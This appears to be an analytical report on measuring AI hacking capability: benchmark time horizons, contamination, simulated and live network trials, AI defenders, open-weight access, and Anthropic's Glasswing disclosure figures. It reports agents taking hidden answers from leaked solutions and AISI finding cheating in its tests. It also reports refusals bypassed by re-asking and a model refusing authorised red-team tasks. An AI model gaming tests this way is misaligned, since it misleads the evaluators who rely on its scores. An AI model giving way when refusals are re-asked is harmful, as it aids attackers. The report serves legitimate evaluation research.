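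AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives no equation, but it credits METR's method and describes the same steps as above. It calculates success rates across tasks of known or estimated length, then works out the length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. If b were 1, this would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. This is plausible, since the trends report, which used different conditions, put the best models' 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. An exact conversion isn't possible because AISI does not give a value of b with these figures.

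### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, whether measured at 50% or 80% reliability. The trends report called eight months an upper bound, so growth might be faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since models that reason at length before answering appeared in late 2024.

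The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of eight months gives 2^(12/8), or growth of about 2.8 times a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 5.9 times. After two years, a line of models that began with a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours at the slower rate and more than 34 hours at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI was unsure whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it gave no new doubling time.

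In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI combined the results of many hacking benchmarks into one index. According to notes on the analysis published by jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test the construction of exploits, so the index provides little evidence about the rest of an attack. AISI's later testing has moved towards simulated networks, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of those rather than the length of separate tasks.

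### Why recent horizons are hard to measure

A time horizon is estimated from where a model starts to fail as tasks get longer, so a model that hardly ever fails has no measurable horizon. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Under the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If a model succeeds at every length, increasing the horizon h always improves the fit of the curve, so the method produces no best estimate. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

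Six tasks are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would have a 26% chance of solving all of six randomly chosen ones, and a model that could solve only 61% would have a 5% chance. Repeating the attempts shows how reliable the model is on those six tasks, but not on others of the same length.

The human times are another weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it timed only a few people on the six longest. An error that changed every task's time by the same proportion would not affect the doubling time. For example, if experts needed half the recorded time for every task, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

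If the estimates of how long experts take were wrong only for the long tasks, the calculated doubling time would be wrong too. Suppose the measured horizon grows from 15 minutes to four hours in just under 19 months, which is four doublings at 4.7 months each. If the "four-hour" tasks really take an expert two hours, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time was 6.3 months. Underestimating the time for the long tasks would instead make the doubling time look too long.

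The token limit makes models look weaker than they are. AISI chose it to compare old and new models on equal terms. In its network tests, AISI has used up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit, and found that performance would probably improve further with more. The newest models gain most from larger budgets, so the limit may hide some of the recent growth in capability. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the limit allows.

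Other benchmarks have also become too easy for the newest models. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag tests because models had come too close to full marks. Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview when it announced the model. Epoch AI observes that early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 relied on nearly saturated tests, which made a large difference in the models' ability to write exploits hard to see until ExploitGym and similar benchmarks appeared.

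### Leaked solutions and exposed flags

A model may have read the solution to a benchmark task during training, a problem known as contamination. It can also find the solution online during the test. In *CTFusion*, a study cited by Milner and colleagues, agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in an established benchmark but only 6.3% in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the strings it submitted came from published solutions.

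GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one to break in. OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated the score, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze.

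Memory may account for only part of the 61-point drop. The original score gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and partial credit for progress, while OpenAI describes the results on the new version as rates of complete success. The new flaws may also be harder. Astra still did much better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so its improvement did not come only from having read more solutions.

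In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published the most detailed check of how models obtain their answers. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks and recorded every command and response. Two AI judges then read the 1,435 attempts to determine whether the agent had carried out an attack before the hidden string first appeared. Security researchers who reviewed 92 of the attempts without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of those that none had.

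The models obtained 1,056 strings, 72.9% of them by carrying out an attack. They worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, which a human reviewer confirmed. The remaining 16.2% were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning.

Leaked solutions caused few of these unsupported successes. In 151 cases the test environment exposed the string, for example in a file that the agent could read without attacking anything. The agent recalled the answer or looked it up in only 17 cases. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach a target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the string from there. Benchmark designers can fix most of the problem by hiding the strings better, which is easier than removing solutions from a model's training data.

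That case also shows that faults in a test can lower scores as well as raise them, since an agent can't attack a target it can't reach. The typical model in this study solved only 36% of Cybench, a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had already approached or reached 100%. The $3 limit and the software that connected the models to their tools probably explain some of the difference. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported successes of the four benchmarks, at 31%, while the lowest was 8.6%.

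### Benchmarks as indicators of a trend

Defenders of these tests usually argue that they can measure change reliably even if they measure ability badly, because a constant error does not hide a trend. AISI does not treat any single result as precise, but argues that the direction and speed of change have been consistent across models, methods and separate sources of data. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period.

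The agreement with METR's estimate is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Both apply the same method to many of the same models, so if the method exaggerates growth, both will be too high. They use different tasks, though, so a few badly chosen hacking problems are unlikely to have produced the trend.

Milner and colleagues' results partly support the defence. When they counted only strings obtained by an attack, every model's score fell by a similar proportion, between 17.4% and 22.6%. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. A score of 50% would fall to between about 39% and 41%. Errors of this size can change the order of models with close scores, and the rankings did shift, but the errors are small compared with a rise from 22% to over 80%.

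However, those six models were all among the strongest available at the time, so the comparison cannot show whether older models benefited as much from shortcuts. More solutions had been published by the time newer models were trained, and newer models may also be better at finding an exposed string. Both effects would make progress look faster than it was. Tasks based on flaws disclosed after a model's training are the best safeguard, but they go out of date quickly and the samples are small, such as OpenAI's 20.

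Even a reliable trend on separate tasks would not show how models perform against defended systems, as AISI acknowledges. Models also seem to have made less progress on harder targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and OpenAI published the results. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

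## Trials in simulated and live networks

A gang that uses one exploit against the hypothetical hospital's remote-access product gains control of one machine. The gang still has to find the records server, obtain an administrator's password and reach the backups. Cyber ranges test whether an AI agent can complete this whole sequence. The agent has to work out which of many machines matter, use a password found on one machine to enter another hours later, and notice when an approach has failed.

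In a long attack, a modest improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of finishing. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 90% per step the chance is 3%, and at 99% it is 72%. If the 95% agent can recover from mistakes by retrying each failed step once, its chance rises from 19% to 92%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and agents often get stuck repeatedly at the same one.

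### AISI's simulated company network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to deceive an employee or break in from the internet. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such an attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

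No model had finished the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives an average for the most capable US models of that summer.

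| Model, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026 version) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to finish, but they are too few to rank models with similar results. Three completions in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5's three completions and the newer Mythos Preview's six (p = 0.37). Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

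AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Results on this range are relevant to utilities, which real intruders also target. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

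Both ranges are easier than most real networks. They have no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. In The Last Ones, the designers also planted a route for the attacker to find. The completions therefore show that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. Some attempts may also have involved cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its tests of hacking ability.

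### Larger networks with fewer clues

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2026) describes a public set of ranges with many more distractions. The researchers tested two stages of an attack separately. In the first, the agent tries to break into a web application from outside. It gets only the application's address and has to find as many as possible of 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. The researchers planted 36 of the vulnerabilities, and another 18 were zero-days when they selected them. In the second stage, the agent tries to spread from an entry point through one of eight company-like networks. These networks contain 156 internal machines, but only 43 are on a route that leads to further access.

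The researchers tested six agents, each built on a different model. Each agent had up to two hours per task, with at most 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network. The table gives each agent's average success rate over three attempts, followed by the share of tasks it solved at least once.

| Model | Web: average | Web: at least once | Network: average | Network: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
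| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which it refused to attack. Several other models did much better with three attempts than with one, because they found different flaws each time.

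Agents failed at the web stage mostly because they never reached the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six interactions away. When the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had, its average success rate doubled to 33.0%.

Detailed hints helped less inside the networks, where GPT-5.5's average rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Agents wasted many steps on machines that had no weakness. In one range, they took over the server that hosted the company's internal wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords they needed to continue, although an experienced intruder would probably have looked there first.

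The two tests differ too much to compare these results directly with GPT-5.5's three completions of The Last Ones, which look stronger. Liu and colleagues' networks contained more irrelevant machines, and their agents had less time. A longer time limit might have raised the scores considerably. The experiment also did not allow a person to step in when an agent got stuck, as a criminal could.

### Professionals and agents on a live university network

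Live networks contain forgotten machines, unusual software and real users, which are hard to simulate. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared professionals and AI agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Both groups started with the access of an ordinary student.

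The Stanford-led team paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. It also ran several existing AI agents and two versions of its own agent system, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other combining models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers counted what these two versions found in their first ten hours.

The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, two of which were false. Each had between 3 and 13 valid findings, and together they identified 49 different vulnerabilities. Nine of the mixed-model agent's 11 findings were valid, as were six of the GPT-5 agent's 11. In one false finding, an agent reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the site had sent it back to the login page.

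Lin and colleagues ranked the mixed-model agent second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Their score adds the seriousness of each flaw to the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The agent would also have ranked second on seriousness alone, and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. The researchers ran each version only once, so a second run might have gone differently.

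The agents and the professionals missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which the agents had trouble using. Both versions of the researchers' agent broke into an old server, but none of the professionals did. Modern browsers refused to open the server's outdated login page, so the professionals gave up, while the agents connected from the command line.

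The GPT-5 agent, the less successful of the two, cost $18 an hour to run. The mixed-model agent, which beat nine professionals, cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. Over ten hours, the cost per valid finding comes to about $30 for the GPT-5 agent, $66 for the mixed-model agent and $87 for an average professional. These figures exclude the time spent checking false reports, which would add most to the cost of the GPT-5 agent.

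The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The trial therefore measured how well agents find weaknesses in a real network, but not whether they could avoid being caught. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes professionals one to two weeks. All the models were older than Mythos Preview, and newer ones would probably do better.

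AISI has since tested frontier models on a copy of its own cloud platform, which it describes as a defended environment. Over two weeks, staff and models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff and models worked together, this case cannot show what the models would have found alone.

### Hardened networks and active defenders

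After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI consulted the UK's NCSC and built harder cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, which remain on in the public versions. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

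Zero Energy is not open to the objection, which critics could raise against the earlier ranges, that the agents were merely retracing a path the designers had laid. The result also makes it much harder to argue that models can take over only badly secured networks. However, besides securing its network in advance, a real organisation can use its staff and software to respond while an attack is under way.

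Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges included antivirus software, decoy services that raise an alarm, and an AI agent acting as a defender. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the attacking agents sometimes altered the file and quickly regained access. But they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which an alert IT team could have used to find them.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested the effect of active defence more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without an AI defender. On an undefended network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 hidden strings within an hour. When the defender could control every machine, the attacker captured none. In one such test, the defender cost $1.31 to run.

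However, the defenders achieved this by blocking all traffic and making every server unreachable. In a hospital, that would stop the attack but also interrupt the service. Defending a single machine barely helped, because the attacker used another machine with the same flaw.

Two larger ranges, designed for professional and military exercises, produced mixed results:

| Network | Without a defender | With Opus 4.6 defending |
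|---|---|---|
| A technology company | Attacker wins in 4 hours 11 minutes and controls 11 machines | Attacker wins in 12 hours 9 minutes and controls 6 machines |
| A healthcare provider and a government agency | Attacker wins after about 48 hours over five sessions | Attacker controls no machines after 6 hours 53 minutes |

In the company network, the defender changed the administrators' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a record of the defender's commands and read the new passwords from it. Human IT teams make the same kind of mistake. The defender still made the attack take three times as long, which could give staff a chance to intervene.

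The second result is less impressive than it looks. The attacker had 48 hours in the undefended run, but the researchers ended the defended run after seven because the attacker had stopped making progress. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker gained only three machines. A weaker AI defender also kept the attacker from gaining any machines, despite putting its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

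The defenders also had a 30-minute head start, maps of the network and administrators' passwords for every machine. Real defenders would have much of this information, but they would not know that an attack was about to begin. On the larger ranges, the researchers ran each combination of network and defender only once. Several of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in AI security or cyber ranges.

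AI defenders seem to lose much of their lead over AI attackers when they have to keep services running. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) summarises 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. Defenders fixed 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while attackers gained entry through 28.3%. When defenders were counted as successful only if they also maintained service and prevented every intrusion, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The paper interprets this as an equilibrium between attack and defence, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for either side.

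### Open-weight models and access controls

AI companies try to keep criminals from using their most capable hacking models by restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI reserved its less restricted models for vetted defenders. Companies can also monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. They lose these options once they publish a model's weights.

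In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on separate tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well on The Last Ones, a cyber range, as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the estimate from ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than separate tasks.

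That estimate compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the large improvement in April 2026, so it did not show whether open-weight developers could match the improvement as quickly. Kimi K3 provided an early indication in July. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which was five months older, and it completed the range once. It was further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

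AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November. AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held, even though open-weight models have become much more capable. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

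The safeguards in open-weight models offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's July tests, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network. Refusals can be unreliable in closed models too. In Lin and colleagues' trial, Claude Code refused to attack the university network, but some of the same Claude models did not refuse when the researchers used them in their own system.

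Cost is not much of a barrier. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model got as far as the leading closed models. With GLM-5.2, 100 attempts would cost a gang $4,600, a small fraction of a typical ransom.

Access controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability by some months, but they can't prevent it if open-weight developers continue to catch up. The delay is useful if defenders act during it. Four months is nearly three times the 43 days that a full fix typically took in Verizon's data, though most of the flaws in that data were never fully fixed. A hospital that doesn't patch its remote-access product gains little from the delay, and one that needs to redesign its network may not finish in time.

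## AI searches for vulnerabilities in real software

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that the makers of important software could search their code for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Mythos Preview and other Claude models have since found tens of thousands of possible flaws. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed it, written a fix and persuaded them to install the fix, and this has not yet happened for most of the possible flaws.

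### Earlier searches

Google's Big Sleep was one of the first AI agents to find a serious flaw in widely used software. In autumn 2024 it found one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google was ready to announce 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found, and a human expert had checked each report before it went out.

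DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested repair as well as discovery in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of these flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote fixes for 11 of them. The organisers could score the fixes largely by running tests, whereas a fix for software in use also needs someone to review it, release it and deal with whatever it breaks.

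### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also gave model access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

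Anthropic justified the restriction by pointing to the model's results. Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The company had no safeguards that could reliably stop criminals from using such a model. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that software makers needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

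In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That was roughly right, if anything slightly too slow. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI judged comparable to the newer Mythos 5, became public in November. Defenders therefore had about seven months' head start over anyone who could download a model.

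### From a candidate to a fix

In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has found and no one has yet checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the fault, rates its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The report goes privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, who decide what to do about it. Some maintainers prefer to receive findings without this review.

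Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its scans of open-source software. Of the May figures below, the number of reports comes from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the number of fixes comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The other May figures come from the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
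|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 of those (94.2%) as real. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had been reported to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says that it and the firms have not had the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws.

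Many findings also turn out to be less serious than the model estimated. In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is reasonable only if the unchecked candidates are as serious as the checked ones. They may be less serious, because the company sends the most serious candidates for review first.

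*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings.

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Anthropic said the May figure was low because most maintainers were still within the 90 days its policy allowed, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The 90-day limit explains less of the November figure. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those would still have been unfixed more than five months later. Some of the unfixed flaws will have needed no fix because they were false alarms or repeats.

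Anthropic's totals include the fixes that maintainers have released, but nobody has published a count of how many users installed them. Much open-source code reaches its users inside commercial products. If the flaw is in a library that the invented hospital's remote-access product uses, the product's maker has to adopt the fixed library and issue its own update before the hospital can install the fix.

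### The dispute over the ledger

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, so it publishes a ledger of hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents describing the flaws. When the company later releases a description, anyone can recompute its hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that the description existed in that form when the hash was published, but not that the finding was correct.

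In July, The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported that the ledger still had the 1,611 entries it opened with in May, and that 126 of these had become CVEs. Both counts come from Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic next updated the ledger around the end of August, and by 2 November it had 7,349 entries. The company counted 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, some of them for the same flaws.

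Garrity's scathing November report for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, including some from sources outside the ledger. These make up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. Only 217 ledger entries were marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 fixes. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, with 202 fixes against 421. By either the ledger's count or the dashboard's, fewer than 2% of the candidates have led to a fix.

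Some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of the ledger. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. VulnCheck also finds it odd that the share of findings confirmed as real rose as duplicates accumulated. The share could rise because Anthropic counts duplicates as real and includes only findings that the outside firms reviewed.

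Duplicates are still a problem for maintainers. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. By November its count had fallen to 3,225 because, Anthropic says, it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports therefore seem to have been duplicates or mistakes.

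Anthropic has explained the delay in much the same way since May, saying that the models find flaws faster than people can check them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of this account. In June he complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking the public to trust figures it would not support with details. The ledger has since addressed part of his complaint, though most candidates are not listed in it.

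### Companies that repair their own software

Companies that found flaws in their own products fixed them much faster. Within about a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team judged false alarms to be rarer than with human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

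Large vendors' release notes also show a jump in patched vulnerabilities. Oracle patched 1,449 in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier. The Next Web reported that Microsoft fixed a record 622 the same month and credited AI. Patch counts can also rise for other reasons, such as a change in what a company includes in an update, but it would be hard to explain Oracle's near-fivefold increase that way.

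These companies employ the people who wrote the code, can test a fix on their own systems, and don't have to negotiate with an outsider about whether a flaw matters. Anthropic makes the same comparison with a separate product, Claude Security. Business customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by November.

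However, customers receive the fixes in larger batches, and an IT team that needed 43 days to install a normal month's patches may not be able to install five times as many in the same time.

### The burden on maintainers

Until recently, maintainers complained mostly about worthless reports of flaws that a chatbot had invented and a person had submitted in the hope of a reward. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026), the founder of the data-transfer program curl, writes that these reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, and they were typically accurate. Many came with a working demonstration of the fault, which used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job. They were also repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and a volunteer has to read them to find out whether they matter.

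The best public test of such reports also comes from curl. On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities that nobody outside the company had reviewed. Stenberg (2026) published the verdict on each in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described.

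Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The share of real faults is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed, while the low share of vulnerabilities helps to explain why maintainers are less impressed. Curl is an unusually hard test because experts have searched its code for years and the project had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial. Two weeks after the reports arrived, the team had not dealt with 11 of the bugs.

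Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Most of its support comes as credits for using Claude, including a $35 million fund, meant partly for patching, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for a model to draft fixes, but not for the hours maintainers spend on them. Some of the fixes proposed to curl were almost exactly right, but more often Stenberg's team had to work out the problem and write the fix themselves.

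### Does early access favour defenders?

The argument for early access is that, if both sides will eventually have equally good models, a head start lets defenders remove the flaws those models would find. An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, but a software maker that finds the same flaw can remove it for every customer at once. The maker also has the source code and can search a new version before releasing it. The Next Web reports that Garrity, despite criticizing Glasswing, also expects frontier models to help defenders harden software more than they help attackers exploit its flaws first.

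Critics can reply that a published fix protects only those who install it, and can lead attackers to the flaw. If attackers have an exploit one day after the fix is published, a hospital that patches on day 43 is exposed for 42 days to a flaw that might have stayed hidden if the software's maker had not searched for it.

Whether the search helps the hospital depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw themselves. If they would have used it for 200 days before anyone noticed, the hospital's expected exposure without the search is 200 days multiplied by that likelihood, so the search reduces exposure if the likelihood is above 21% (42 ÷ 200). For a hospital that patches on day three, the threshold is 1%. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the exposure the search causes, because attackers never exploit most published flaws.

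Better models make attackers more likely to find a flaw, which strengthens the case for searching first. Criminals have already made at least one zero-day exploit with AI. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But one search does not find every flaw. The security company AISLE says it found six vulnerabilities in curl within days of Mythos and an OpenAI tool reporting none (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*).

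From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers less time to fix flaws, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. It will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45. It will release full technical details 30 days after a fix becomes available, down from 45. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch will therefore finish 13 days after the details come out, rather than two days before. Infrastructure software that is hard to update can get a longer deadline. The new policy does not cover findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company has not said which deadline applies to those.

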